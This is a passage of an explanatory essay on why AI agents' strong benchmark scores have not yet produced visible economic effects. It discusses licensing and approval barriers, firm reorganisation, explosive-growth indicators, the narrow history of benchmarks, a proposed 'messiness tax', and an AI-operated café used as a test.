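A firm may also have good reasons to keep people in jobs that an agent could do, however accurate the agent is. If the law requires a licensed engineer to sign a bridge design, the firm needs an engineer even if an agent drew every page correctly. A bank might not let an agent see customers' accounts, and a hospital's insurer may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has approved.

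Reorganising a firm can take even longer. OpenAI compares AI to electricity, which brought large gains only decades later, after factories rearranged their floors around motors at each machine instead of just replacing the steam engine with electric power. Office work has a similar problem, because people spend much of their time looking for information and waiting for others. If a report takes ten days, nine of them spent waiting for data and approvals, an agent that writes it instantly cuts the total time by only 10%.

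This explanation suits OpenAI, since it implies that the customer has to change rather than the product. Some of the barriers also partly reflect the limits of what agents can do. Managers insist on approvals because work contains mistakes, and an agent that made fewer mistakes would need fewer approvals. Many jobs include finding the right file or persuading a colleague to answer, so an agent that can't do these things isn't ready to take over those jobs. A licence requirement, however, would remain even if the agent never made a mistake.

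Many of these barriers are low at OpenAI, where staff have ample access to the agents and the company has a strong incentive to adapt its work to them. Employees have delegated far more than before, yet OpenAI still employs lawyers and recruiters, and its researchers still decide what to work on. This suggests that limited access and the need to reorganise work aren't the only obstacles, although OpenAI's lawyers still need licences.

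The lack of a visible effect on the whole economy is even weaker evidence that agents aren't ready for autonomous work. They could be ready to take over many kinds of office work and still be far from producing explosive growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Productivity growth had not changed noticeably. One of the two strong signs was the share of income going to capital rather than labour, which had been rising since long before ChatGPT.

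### Why benchmarks ran ahead of economic impact

Most benchmarks weren't designed to predict economic impact. Epoch AI notes that the majority have tested fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports. This is partly because researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2016 language-model researchers rarely thought their models could do useful paid work, so they had little reason to build expensive tests of it. Simple, cheap tasks were enough to compare weak models. Models then mastered those tasks before anyone had built more realistic ones, and scores rose without much economic effect.

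That explanation fits the older exams better than it fits GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, which are meant to measure valuable work. Scores on those two have also risen quickly. The remaining gap probably comes more from things that even these tests omit, such as unclear requests and the effort of checking work, and from barriers inside firms.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes a "messiness tax", the drop in performance when models move from benchmarks to real work. The tax may be a constant fraction. For example, if messy conditions cut the length of task a model can handle to a tenth, a model with a ten-hour time horizon on clean tasks could manage one hour of real work. Its horizon would have to double 3.3 times before it could manage ten hours. Performance on real work would then lag behind benchmark performance but improve at the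 same rate, and a flat period in the economic data could end quickly. If the tax is instead higher for longer tasks, because they involve more people and more unstated requirements, the gap would widen. The essay expresses skepticism that this happens, but it had few field experiments to draw on.

Some newer tests avoid the problem by making the economic result part of the test. Epoch AI mentions Andon Café, which an AI agent owns and operates. Its customers pay with their own money, and its suppliers and regulators are real. The café's accounts can show whether it makes a profit, and its records could show how often a person had to step in, but one café can't show what agents would do in an accounting firm.
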